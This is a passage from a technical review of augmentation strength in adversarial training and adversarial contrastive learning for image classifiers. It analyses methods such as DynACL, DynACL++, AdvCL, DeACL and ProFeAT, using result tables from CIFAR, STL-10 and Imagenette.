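The third term of the bound suggests that larger networks should gain more from strong augmentation, and the second set of DeepMind results is mostly consistent with this. The table shows the effect of replacing mild augmentation with CutMix, using weight averaging throughout.

| Network | Extra images | Change in standard accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
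|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | −2.6 points | +1.8 points |
| WRN-28-10 | No | +1.8 points | +3.1 points |
| WRN-70-16 (267 million weights) | No | +1.2 points | +2.9 points |
| WRN-28-10 | Yes | +0.5 points | −1.0 points |
| WRN-70-16 | Yes | +1.7 points | +0.7 points |

The small ResNet-18 gained robustness but lost standard accuracy, while the wide networks gained both. With half a million extra images, CutMix made WRN-28-10 less robust but still helped the network seven times its size. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the drop in robustness to limited capacity, since a smaller network can't make full use of both the extra images and the altered ones. Without extra data, though, the largest network gained no more than the WRN-28-10.

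*AROID* (2023) describes this trade-off with two quantities that Li and Spratling had studied the same year. Diversity is the variety of altered images the network trains on, and hardness is how difficult those images are to learn under attack. Raising either reduces robust overfitting, but once the images become harder than the network can fit, accuracy falls and robustness may fall too. Less overfitting is therefore not enough to show that an augmentation works, as earlier results with cutout and mixup had shown. The best hardness also depends on the network and the training method, so settings tuned for one combination may work poorly for another. *AROID* therefore trains a second network to choose the augmentation for each image during training.

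Li and Spratling's recipe, IDBH, combines a modified crop, colour and shape changes, and random erasing. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports independent results for it. With IDBH, robust accuracy under the hardest attack fell only from 50.66% at the best epoch to 50.00% at the last. With IDBH and the study's simplified training method, the best and final figures were both 51.54%, and weight averaging raised both to 52.30%. A well-chosen augmentation can therefore nearly eliminate robust overfitting, although other changes to training still improve the final robustness.

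The amount of data per class also matters. RandAugment helped on the unbalanced CIFAR-10, where some classes have few images, but lowered performance by 3.4 points on the standard version. The two studies used different settings, so the shortage of data may explain only part of the difference. Addepalli and colleagues also report their largest gains on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

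### Should training become harder or easier?

Augmentation strength can also change during training, and there are reasons to either increase or decrease it. Starting with weak augmentation and strengthening it lets the network fit easy images while its features are still poor, which is meant to keep training stable. DAJAT similarly makes the attack stronger during training, raising its limit linearly while keeping the augmentation the same. This helps prevent gradient masking, which is a risk with only two attack steps.

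Moving from strong to weak augmentation is meant to let the network learn first from varied images and then adapt to images like those in the test set. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) mentions earlier work in which ordinary classifiers trained on augmented images improved when they finished training on clean ones. Annealing in adversarial contrastive learning follows the same order.

A schedule that ends with strong augmentation leaves the largest distribution gap when training stops. One that ends with weak augmentation removes variety late in training, which is when supervised networks overfit, so in supervised training it could bring back the problem that augmentation was meant to fix. This risk is lower for ACL because its robust accuracy rises throughout training.

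### Is matching two attacked views harmful in itself?

Some supervised methods also ask the network to treat two views of one image alike. An example from current work is RAAT, which Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, introduce to reduce the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. It augments an image twice, attacks both views, and blends the attacked views into a single picture. The extra loss term is

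$$\ell\big(f(\lambda x_1' + (1 - \lambda)x_2'),\; \lambda f(x_1) + (1 - \lambda) f(x_2)\big)$$

where x₁ and x₂ are the clean views, x₁′ and x₂′ are the attacked ones, and λ sets the proportions of the blend. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for one clean view and 0.7 for the other, an equal blend of the attacked views should get 0.8. Wang and colleagues report a better trade-off than 14 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also describe an earlier method, Cons-AT, which asks for consistent predictions on two attacked views. Methods of that type were mainly meant to reduce robust overfitting.

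This closely resembles ACL, which also pulls together the network's outputs for two attacked views of one photograph. With labels, such matching can accompany better robustness, so it isn't always harmful. But the supervised methods match predictions over a few classes, which is much less demanding than ACL's task of matching detailed representations while keeping every other image apart. RAAT's loss is also defined for any pair of augmentations, and its definition doesn't establish how strong they can be.

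### How much of the harm comes from adversarial training?

The supervised results suggest that strong augmentation is most useful when the network is large, labelled images are few and the augmentation preserves local detail. Weight averaging or separate normalisation layers can determine whether strong augmentation helps or hurts. It does most harm when a small network must fit very hard images, or when extra data already provide variety.

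ACL usually trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with crops that enlarge tiny patches and the same normalisation layers for every attacked view. Judging by the supervised results, a model trained under these conditions would probably lose some robustness even with labels. In supervised training, colour jitter at full contrastive strength lowers robustness by about 1.3 points and AutoAugment by up to 1.9, both less than the 4.2 points that ACL gained at half strength. The rest could come from the contrastive loss, but it could equally come from the enlarged crops, which no supervised comparison that gives figures includes.

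## How does DynACL weaken augmentation during training, and what does it gain?

The best fixed augmentation strength closed only about half of the gap in robust accuracy between ACL and supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues therefore designed DynACL (Dynamic Adversarial Contrastive Learning), which changes the strength during training. It starts with the full-strength augmentations used in contrastive learning, so that the encoder learns to group images by class. It then weakens them step by step, so that training ends on images close to those in the test set.

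### The schedule

At epoch t, the augmentation strength is

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T}$$

T is the total number of epochs, K is the number of epochs between changes, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Luo and colleagues use T = 1000 and K = 50, so the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. At epoch 120, for example, t/K is 2.4, which rounds down to 2, so s is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90. Luo and colleagues describe the schedule as ending at s = 0, but the formula stops at 0.05 because the next drop would come at epoch 1000, when training is over.

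DynACL also changes the balance of the loss. ACL gives the clean and adversarial contrastive losses equal weight, whereas DynACL moves weight from the clean loss to the adversarial one as the augmentation weakens:

$$w(t) = \lambda\,(1 - s(t))$$

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = (1 - w(t))\,\ell_{\text{NCE}}(g_c;\, s(t)) + (1 + w(t))\,\ell_{\text{AdvNCE}}(g_a;\, s(t))$$

As before, g_c is the encoder with its clean normalisation layers, g_a is the same encoder with its adversarial normalisation layers, and ℓ_AdvNCE is the contrastive loss on attacked views. The reweighting rate λ is 2/3, and setting it to 0 gives ACL's loss. The table shows how the recipe and the two weights change together.

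| Epochs | s | Smallest share of the area a crop keeps | Chance of colour jitter | Clean weight | Adversarial weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1.00 | 10% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250–299 | 0.75 | 32.5% | 60% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500–549 | 0.50 | 55% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750–799 | 0.25 | 77.5% | 20% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 4% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

In the last block, both views keep their original colours in about 90% of positive pairs, and a crop trims the picture by a pixel or so. The two views of the bird then differ by little more than a mirror flip and the attack.

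DynACL also uses two techniques from BYOL. It takes the momentum encoder, BYOL's slowly updated target network, as the final encoder. It applies a stop-gradient, so each update backpropagates the loss through only one of the two views.

### Why don't the classes come apart again?

Such weak augmentation creates almost no overlap, so the late training task does not pull one bird towards another. The four-image example suggests why images of the same class may stay grouped anyway. After medium augmentation, both birds are at one point on the circle and both lorries are at the opposite point. Weak augmentation then favours spacing all four images evenly. The shortest way to do this moves the birds apart on one side and the lorries apart on the other, so a straight line still separates the classes.

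The learning rate probably helps too. It follows a cosine curve, falling to half its starting value by epoch 500 and below 1% by epoch 950, so the updates are smallest when augmentation is weakest.

### DynACL++

Contrastive training teaches the encoder to tell individual images apart, but the test asks it to tell classes apart. DynACL++ adds a short second stage to reduce this mismatch, still without true labels:

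1. Pass the training images through the encoder with its clean normalisation layers, and group the representations with k-means. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearest of k cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. The cluster numbers become pseudo-labels.
2. Freeze the encoder, now with its adversarial normalisation layers, and train a linear classifier on the pseudo-labels for 10 epochs with unperturbed images. This step is linear probing.
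3. Unfreeze the encoder and train it together with the classifier for 25 epochs, using the TRADES loss.

Clustering uses the clean layers because, as in ACL, they separate unperturbed images better. Linear probing comes first because an untrained classifier makes arbitrary errors, and correcting them would disturb the features the encoder has already learned.

The third step has the same form as supervised adversarial training, but with guessed labels, so DynACL++'s results don't show what contrastive training can achieve on its own.

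The code that Luo and colleagues released runs this second stage separately for linear and full fine-tuning. The linear version keeps only the adversarial set of normalisation layers, while the full version keeps both sets. The DynACL++ figures for the two protocols therefore come from different encoders.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives robust accuracy after standard linear fine-tuning, with standard accuracy in brackets. AdvCL appears twice because its pseudo-labels can come from a model trained on the same dataset or from one trained on ImageNet.

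| Dataset | Supervised | ACL | AdvCL | AdvCL with ImageNet | DynACL | DynACL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.23% (84.35%) | 37.62% (79.32%) | 37.46% (73.23%) | 42.57% (80.85%) | 45.04% (77.41%) | 46.46% (79.81%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.27% (58.98%) | 15.68% (45.34%) | 15.45% (37.58%) | 19.78% (48.34%) | 19.25% (45.73%) | 20.05% (52.26%) |
| STL-10 | 29.21% (49.38%) | 33.24% (71.21%) | 45.26% (72.11%) | – | 46.59% (69.67%) | 47.21% (70.93%) |

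DynACL is much more robust than ACL on all three datasets. The comparison is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the two encoders have almost the same standard accuracy. Of the images each encoder classifies correctly without an attack, ACL still classifies 35% correctly under attack and DynACL 42%, which is slightly more than supervised training achieves. DynACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still 4 points below that of supervised training because DynACL classifies far fewer images correctly without an attack.

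The main claim is that a self-supervised method beat its supervised counterpart for the first time. On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ leads by 0.23 points in robust accuracy but is 4.5 points behind in standard accuracy. The supervised baseline is the plain method of Mądry and colleagues with well-tuned settings. Stronger supervised methods do better, and Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 50.00% with mild augmentation under an attack of similar severity. On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ is 3.2 points behind even the plain baseline. Its large lead on STL-10, like ACL's smaller one, comes mainly from the unlabelled images.

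Luo and colleagues also claim that AdvCL, even with ImageNet pseudo-labels, is inferior to both versions of their method. This is not true of their own CIFAR-100 results, where AdvCL with ImageNet pseudo-labels beats DynACL on both measures. On STL-10, AdvCL uses neither annealing nor ImageNet, but it comes within 1.3 points of DynACL's robust accuracy and has higher standard accuracy. So pseudo-labels can sometimes provide much of the benefit that annealing does.

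### How much survives fine-tuning?

DynACL's advantage shrinks as fine-tuning changes more of the network. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, with standard accuracy in brackets.

| Encoder | Standard linear | Adversarial linear | Adversarial full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23% (84.35%) | 47.00% (83.22%) | 48.96% (80.23%) |
| ACL | 37.62% (79.32%) | 40.91% (76.57%) | 49.46% (82.11%) |
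| DynACL | 45.04% (77.41%) | 45.72% (72.87%) | 50.54% (81.84%) |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% (79.81%) | 47.95% (78.84%) | 50.31% (81.94%) |

DynACL's lead over ACL on CIFAR-10 is 7.42 points with standard linear fine-tuning, 4.81 with adversarial linear fine-tuning and 1.08 with full fine-tuning. Anyone who plans to retrain the whole network on labelled images therefore gains little from it on this dataset. With full fine-tuning, DynACL++ is slightly behind DynACL. This is unsurprising, since 25 epochs of TRADES with guessed labels can add little when 25 epochs with true labels follow.

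Part of the 1.08 points could come from how Luo and colleagues fully fine-tuned DynACL. They passed clean images through the clean normalisation layers while generating the attack, a step their description doesn't include for the baselines.

DynACL++ also achieved higher robust accuracy than ACL when few labels were available. In this test, which followed Jiang and colleagues, a classifier trained on the labelled images predicted labels for the rest, and the whole network was then fine-tuned on all the images. With 1% of the labels, DynACL++ reached 46.95% robust accuracy and ACL reached 45.65%. With 10%, the figures were 48.56% and 45.47%.

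### Which change produces the gain?

Adding annealing to ACL, together with the new loss weights and the BYOL techniques, raised robust accuracy by 7.42 points. Adding only the pseudo-label stage raised it by 5.62 points. Adding both raised it by 8.84 points, well below the 13.04 the two gains would total if they were independent.

| Pre-training | Without post-processing | With post-processing |
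|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62% (79.32%) | 43.24% (77.40%) |
| DynACL | 45.04% (77.41%) | 46.46% (79.81%) |

The overlap suggests that both changes repair some of the same damage. However, post-processing lowered standard accuracy by 1.9 points for ACL and raised it by 2.4 points for DynACL.

The BYOL techniques contribute almost nothing to robustness, but they hide part of the cost of annealing:

| Version | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
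|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62% | 79.32% |
| With annealing and reweighting | 44.92% | 75.76% |
| With stop-gradient as well | 45.02% | 75.00% |
| With the momentum encoder as well (DynACL) | 45.04% | 77.41% |

DynACL's standard accuracy is 1.91 points lower than ACL's. The dynamic strategy alone lowers it by 3.56 points, and the momentum encoder raises it by 2.41. Overlap theory would predict that a long period of weak augmentation lowers standard accuracy.

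DynACL's strength averages 0.525 over all epochs, close to the best fixed value of 0.5. ACL at that fixed value reached 41.79%, about 3 points less than DynACL in the second row, so the average strength can't account for the whole gain. The difference must come mostly from the order of the strengths or from the changing loss weights.

To separate annealing from reweighting, one has to look at DynACL++, because Luo and colleagues varied λ only there. They also varied the decay period K:

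| λ | K | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 44.81% | 77.83% |
| 1/3 | 50 | 45.63% | 79.55% |
| 1/2 | 50 | 46.23% | 79.85% |
| 2/3 | 50 | 46.46% | 79.81% |
| 1 | 50 | 46.01% | 80.46% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 45.77% | 80.26% |
| 2/3 | 25 | 45.99% | 79.62% |
| 2/3 | 100 | 45.79% | 79.79% |

With λ = 0, the loss weights stay equal and only the augmentation changes. DynACL then reaches 44.81%, compared with 43.24% for ACL with the same post-processing. So after post-processing, annealing adds about 1.6 points, a little of which may come from the BYOL techniques, and reweighting adds about 1.7. Annealing may well add more without post-processing, but Luo and colleagues don't report that result for DynACL with λ = 0, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the 7.42 points comes from weaker augmentation.

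Giving the clean loss less weight raises standard accuracy, probably because the evaluation uses the adversarial normalisation layers even for clean test images, and only the adversarial loss trains those layers directly.

The decay period K matters less. The strength falls by 0.001 every epoch with K = 1 and by 0.1 every 100 epochs with K = 100, yet robust accuracy stays within 0.7 points.

Luo and colleagues suggest that very frequent changes give the encoder too little time to learn from each kind of image. But they don't report how much results vary between pre-training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

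The same doubt applies to DynACL's win over supervised training. Of the eight settings in the table, only the chosen one beats the supervised baseline of 46.23%, and λ = 1/2 matches that baseline.

### The unexplained "constant" result

Luo and colleagues also compare DynACL++ with a constant schedule, which scored 40.76% robust and 70.83% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 5.7 points below that of DynACL++, but annealing may not account for the whole gap, because ACL with post-processing also has constant strength and scored 43.24% and 77.40%. The two constant-strength runs must differ in some other way, and Luo and colleagues never state which strength they used for the constant schedule.

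The most likely explanation is a weak fixed strength, because standard accuracy falls as fixed augmentation becomes weaker, and 70.83% is far below any other standard accuracy the paper reports for ACL or DynACL on CIFAR-10. The strength was probably below 0.5, since ACL at s = 0.5 reached 41.79% robust accuracy even without post-processing. If so, the comparison shows only that annealing beats a poor choice of fixed strength. Post-processed ACL at full strength is a better baseline, and against it the advantage falls to 3.2 points. The most informative baseline would be post-processed ACL at s = 0.5, which the paper doesn't report.

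### Does the augmentation have to become so weak?

In one variant, the strength falls to 0.3 by epoch 700 and stays there. With this schedule, DynACL++ reached 45.89% robust and 80.14% standard accuracy, compared with 46.46% and 79.81% for the full schedule. Lowering the strength almost to zero, as the full schedule does, therefore raised robust accuracy by about half a point and reduced standard accuracy by a third of a point. At s = 0.3, a crop can still remove 27% of the picture, so training doesn't need to end on nearly unaltered images to get most of the benefit. However, post-processing may have made up for some of the difference.

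Ending training with weak augmentation didn't cause robust overfitting. DynACL's robust accuracy kept rising in runs of up to 2,000 epochs without post-processing. Supervised adversarial training began to overfit soon after epoch 100, and its robust accuracy eventually fell by 12 points.

Luo and colleagues also found that the loss changes more gently around the weights of DynACL++ than around those of ACL, and they offer this as an explanation for DynACL++'s robustness. But TRADES post-processing could have this effect by itself, and they didn't make the same comparison for DynACL without it.

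Annealing adds almost no computation. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, pre-training took 32.7 hours for ACL, 29.4 for DynACL and 105.0 for AdvCL. DynACL is faster than ACL because of the stop-gradient, and post-processing adds about an hour.

### Tests by another group

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) re-tested DynACL as a baseline for their extension of it in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*. They repeated the fine-tuning three times from the released weights and reported the median, which checks the evaluation but not the pre-training.

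| Encoder and dataset | Luo and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, CIFAR-10 | 37.62% (79.32%) | 37.39% (78.27%) |
| DynACL, CIFAR-10 | 45.04% (77.41%) | 45.05% (75.39%) |
| DynACL, CIFAR-100 | 19.25% (45.73%) | 19.31% (45.67%) |
| DynACL, STL-10 | 46.59% (69.67%) | 46.49% (69.59%) |

The robust accuracies agree closely, but DynACL's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 2 points lower in the re-test, which puts DynACL 2.9 points behind ACL instead of 1.9. The lower accuracy is close to what Luo and colleagues report for DynACL without its momentum encoder, but neither paper explains the difference.

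Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both methods with the DynACL code and found a lead of 1.10 points after full fine-tuning, so the small advantage there seems real. DynACL without post-processing led by only 0.15 points with 1% of the labels and by 1.4 points with 10%.

DynACL's advantage over ACL depends on the attack. DynACL was 5 to 7 points more robust against the two improved forms of PGD in AutoAttack, but only 1.1 points more robust (50.06% to 48.98%) against the gradient-free Square Attack. The benefit is therefore mainly against attackers who have access to the network's weights. Gradient masking doesn't explain the difference, because it would make Square Attack more successful than the PGD attacks, and Square Attack was the least successful.

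Xu and colleagues then pre-trained DynACL themselves on other networks, without the BYOL techniques. It reached 47.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 and 47.19% with a ResNet-50, about 2 points more than with the ResNet-18. A WRN-28-10 reached only 41.13%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a batch of 128 images, a quarter of the usual size. On Imagenette, at 256 by 256 pixels, DynACL reached 57.15% with a ResNet-18 and 58.98% with a ResNet-50. The method therefore works on larger networks and images, but it is unclear how much annealing contributes because Xu and colleagues didn't train ACL in the same settings.

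### Corrupted images and new datasets

An encoder that finishes training on nearly unaltered CIFAR-10 images might become too specialised to them. Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at several levels of severity. After standard linear fine-tuning, ACL was more accurate than DynACL at every level they tested. They suggest that DynACL overfits because its augmentation is weak late in training.

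Their figures give this explanation little support. DynACL trailed ACL by 2.9 points on clean images, 2.7 at the mildest corruption and 0.3 at the most severe (62.51% to 62.78%), so corruption did no more damage to DynACL than to ACL. The CIFAR-100 results support the explanation slightly better, since the two encoders were level on clean images and DynACL fell 1.2 points behind at the most severe corruption.

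Moving an encoder to a new dataset is a more demanding test. The table gives robust accuracy, with standard accuracy in brackets.

| Pre-training → test | ACL, standard linear | DynACL, standard linear | ACL, full | DynACL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 9.98% (32.61%) | 11.01% (27.66%) | 22.67% (56.05%) | 24.17% (55.61%) |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 25.41% (56.53%) | 28.52% (52.45%) | 32.66% (61.41%) | 35.25% (63.29%) |
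| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 18.72% (60.90%) | 25.23% (59.12%) | 44.07% (75.19%) | 47.40% (77.92%) |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 21.77% (46.19%) | 23.17% (47.54%) | 28.76% (56.16%) | 31.17% (58.35%) |

With a frozen encoder, pre-training on CIFAR-10 with DynACL lowered standard accuracy on the new dataset by 4 to 5 points, a larger drop than on CIFAR-10 itself, which is consistent with some specialisation. With full fine-tuning, however, DynACL's robust accuracy was 1.5 to 3.3 points higher than ACL's, a larger lead than when the dataset stayed the same. The CIFAR-10 results may therefore understate how useful annealing is for a network that will be retrained on different images.

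The fine-tuning settings also affect these results. AutoLoRa, which chooses the learning rate and similar settings automatically, raised the standard accuracy on STL-10 of DynACL pre-trained on CIFAR-10 from 52.45% to 58.24%. That is higher than ACL's 56.53% with ordinary settings, although ACL might improve with AutoLoRa too.

RobustSSL, a public leaderboard for robust self-supervised encoders, addresses this problem with common fine-tuning code and pre-trained models. It covers all three fine-tuning protocols, offers both hand-chosen settings and AutoLoRa, and reports standard accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and average accuracy over five levels of corruption. Having all three measures is useful for a method like DynACL, which is well ahead of ACL on one and behind it on another.

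### Other schedules that weaken or adapt augmentation

Before DynACL, weakening augmentation at the end had already helped ordinary training. *Data Augmentation Revisited* (2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs with mixup or AutoAugment, then for 50 epochs on the original images. The test loss ended lower than with augmentation throughout. This method switches abruptly to the original images and uses them for only the last ninth of training, whereas DynACL spends half its epochs at a strength of 0.5 or less.

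*Data Augmentation Revisited* attributes the benefit of ending training on original images to removing the distribution gap. *Affinity and Diversity* found that this explanation is incomplete. It compared ordinary training in which augmentation was switched off partway through with training that never used augmentation. For many harmful augmentations, switching off only brought accuracy back to the unaugmented level, as expected if the distribution gap were the only problem. But some augmentations that lowered accuracy when used throughout raised it above the unaugmented level when used only at the start. For example, rotating images by a fixed 20 degrees had this effect when limited to the first third of training. Early augmentation can therefore leave a lasting benefit, even in supervised training, where labels already group the images.

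Luo and colleagues did not try switching abruptly from strong to weak augmentation, which would be a simple test of whether DynACL needs its gradual schedule. They also did not try running the schedule backwards, from weak to strong. That would be even more informative, because it would keep the average strength about the same and change only the order.

A schedule could also respond to the network instead of following a timetable. In *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Zhu and Yu (2023) argue that the best mix of augmentations changes as the encoder learns. Their method, AdDA, adjusts the mix during training using feedback from the network. On ImageNet-100, it improved on MoCo v2, an established contrastive method, by 1.11% in linear evaluation. AdDA involves no adversarial training, so its feedback doesn't take robustness into account. An adversarial version would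 need a way to detect, without labels, when strong augmentation starts to do more harm than good.

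## Can the two objectives be given different images?

DynACL changes augmentation strength over time, but at any point its clean and adversarial losses use the same strength. The alternative is to use strong and mild augmentation at the same time. Representation learning keeps the heavy crops and colour changes that create augmentation overlap, while the attack starts from a mildly augmented image that is closer to the test images.

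### Attacking the whole photograph

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, objected to attacking crops two years before DynACL. A small crop of the bird may help the encoder learn, they argue, but a real attacker perturbs the full picture. Their method, AdvCL, therefore leaves the two strongly augmented views clean and adds the original photograph as a third view. The contrastive attack perturbs only that view:

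$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell_{\text{CL}}(\tau_1(x),\, \tau_2(x),\, x + \delta)$$

Here x is the unaugmented photograph, τ₁(x) and τ₂(x) are its two augmented views, and ℓ_CL is a version of InfoNCE for several views, with one term for each ordered pair, so three views give six terms. The attack alters the unaugmented photograph so that its representation moves away from those of the enlarged head and the bluish body. Training then pulls all three representations back together.

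AdvCL also uses a fourth view that contains only the photograph's high-frequency components, which are its edges and fine texture. It adds a classification loss on pseudo-labels, with its own attack. The pseudo-labels usually come from a model trained on ImageNet without labels.

Fan and colleagues trained AdvCL with different sets of views to test which view to attack. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with standard linear fine-tuning, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20.

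| Views in the contrastive loss | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked crop, one clean crop | 42.12% | 77.07% |
| Two attacked crops | 42.48% | 73.12% |
| Two attacked crops, two clean crops | 43.51% | 74.22% |
| Attacked photograph, two clean crops | 50.19% | 80.17% |
| The same, with the high-frequency view | 50.45% | 80.85% |

"Crop" here means a view with the full set of strong augmentations. Moving the attack from the crops to the whole photograph raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points and standard accuracy by 6. The high-frequency view added very little. The last run has the same scores as the complete method, so all these runs seem to include the pseudo-labels.

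This is the most direct evidence that the attack's starting image matters, but PGD-20 probably exaggerates the gain. Fan and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for the different sets of views, but in their main comparison, AdvCL's robust accuracy was 7.6 points higher than ACL's under PGD-20 and only 3.4 points higher under AutoAttack (42.57% versus 39.13%).

In Luo and colleagues' re-run of AdvCL, robust accuracy fell by 5.1 points and standard accuracy by 7.6 when the pseudo-labels came from a model trained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. But when Fan and colleagues made a similar change, with ten clusters, AdvCL lost only 0.35 points under PGD-20 and half a point of standard accuracy. Even without pseudo-labels, their encoder had 77.73% standard accuracy, 4.5 points above the re-run. The re-run may therefore understate AdvCL's performance without ImageNet and overstate the benefit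 of better pseudo-labels.

### Learning first, becoming robust afterwards

AdvCL still optimises all its objectives together. DeACL argues that the combined task is too hard, so it splits training into two stages and gives each stage its own images.

1. Train an ordinary encoder with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, using strong augmentation and no attack. Then freeze it. This encoder is the teacher.
2. Pass each image through the teacher with mild augmentation. The resulting representation is the target for that image.
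3. Attack the mild image with five PGD steps, so that a second encoder, the student, gives an output as far from the target as possible.
4. Train the student to match the target on the clean image and to give similar outputs for the clean and attacked images.

Write d(a, b) for one minus the cosine similarity of a and b. With T for the teacher and S for the student, the student's loss is

$$\ell = d\big(S(x),\, T(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(S(x + \delta),\, S(x)\big)$$

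with λ = 2. Suppose the student's output for the clean bird has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target, and its output for the attacked bird has a similarity of 0.6 to its output for the clean one. The loss is 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9. The form resembles TRADES, with the teacher's output in place of a label. Zhang and colleagues also tried matching the attacked image directly to the target, which worked less well.

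The student does not need negatives or augmentation overlap. If the teacher gives two birds similar representations, their targets are already close together, and the student learns this arrangement by matching each target separately. Giving every image the same output would fail to match the targets, so the loss discourages collapse.

On CIFAR-10, DeACL reached 45.31% robust and 80.17% standard accuracy with standard linear fine-tuning. Its robust accuracy is almost the same as DynACL's, and its standard accuracy is nearly 3 points higher. After adversarial full fine-tuning, DeACL reached 50.39% robust and 83.95% standard accuracy, so most of its robustness advantage over other encoders disappears here too.

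Pursuing the two objectives in sequence, as DeACL does, also takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues reason that if self-supervised learning needs M times as many epochs as supervised learning, and an attack makes each epoch N times slower, doing both at once takes about M × N times as long, while doing them in sequence takes about M + N times as long. With their examples of M = 10 and N = 7, that is 70 against 17. They measured 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL and 12.60 for AdvCL.

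Later work has used DeACL to make existing encoders robust. Starting with a good encoder makes the compute-heavy first stage unnecessary. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) uses DeACL partly because fine-tuning a published encoder takes much less compute than adversarial training from scratch.

### Why doesn't a larger student gain more?

ProFeAT starts from the same teacher and student but addresses a weakness of DeACL on large networks. Addepalli and colleagues retrained DeACL with their own SimCLR teacher on a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10. The wider network raised DeACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.7 points.

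Addepalli and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the teacher's task and the student's. SimCLR trains the teacher to recognise which views come from the same photograph, so its representation emphasises features that help with that task. A student that copies the representation closely will emphasise the same features, although it will eventually be used to classify images under attack. A larger student can copy more closely, which makes the problem worse.

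One solution is to compare teacher and student partly after a projection head. In a test on CIFAR-100, adding a head to the student reduced the similarity between the two encoders' own representations from 0.78 to 0.18. Standard accuracy rose from 50.71% to 57.51%, while robust accuracy fell slightly, from 24.63% to 24.10%.

The final method reuses the teacher's SimCLR head for both networks and keeps it frozen. It applies the same form of loss in two places:

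$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ell_{\text{encoder}} + \ell_{\text{head}}\right), \qquad \ell_{\bullet} = d\big(S(x_S),\, T(x_T)\big) + \beta\, d\big(S(x_S + \delta),\, S(x_S)\big)$$

S and T are the encoders' outputs in ℓ_encoder and the projection heads' outputs in ℓ_head. The weight β is 8. x_T and x_S are two versions of the same photograph, one for the teacher and one for the student. The attack optimizes δ to separate the student's output from the teacher's after the head and also to move the student's representation.

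The table gives robust accuracy with standard linear fine-tuning, with standard accuracy in brackets. The DeACL and ProFeAT figures are averages of three runs.

| Network and dataset | Supervised TRADES | DeACL, retrained | ProFeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47.60% (83.74%) | 48.15% (80.05%) | 47.02% (81.68%) |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.59% (85.50%) | 48.85% (83.83%) | 51.95% (87.62%) |
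| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 23.14% (59.07%) | 21.91% (51.53%) | 22.61% (53.47%) |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 25.72% (59.87%) | 23.82% (52.92%) | 26.81% (61.08%) |

On the wide network, ProFeAT beats supervised TRADES on both measures and both datasets. This is stronger evidence than DynACL++'s narrow win over plain supervised training, because ProFeAT also leads on standard accuracy. But with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ProFeAT is 1.1 points less robust than the retrained DeACL. DeACL scored 2.8 points higher with the new teacher than in its original paper, a gain as large as many of the differences between methods in this field.

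### Should the strong images go to the teacher or the student?

DeACL gives both networks mild images during its second stage. ProFeAT reverses the usual advice by giving the teacher mild images and the attacked student strong ones. The mild images are meant to make the teacher's targets more reliable, and the strong ones to expose the student to a wider range of attacks.

Addepalli and colleagues compared the possible combinations on CIFAR-100 with the wide network. "Mild" means padding and cropping, and robust accuracy is under GAMA.

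| Teacher's image | Student's image | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The same mild version | 25.29% | 56.57% |
| Mild | A different mild version | 25.39% | 56.95% |
| AutoAugment | Mild | 26.14% | 57.28% |
| AutoAugment | The same AutoAugment version | 27.21% | 60.76% |
| AutoAugment | A different AutoAugment version | 28.15% | 59.51% |
| Mild | AutoAugment | 27.41% | 61.05% |

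Most of the improvement comes from giving the student AutoAugment. Giving the teacher a mild image instead of the student's AutoAugment version adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy and 0.3 of standard accuracy, little more than the variation between runs. The student was most robust when each network received a separate random strong version of the image. The ablation is therefore good evidence for varying the attacked images, but weak evidence for pairing a mild teacher image with a strong student image.

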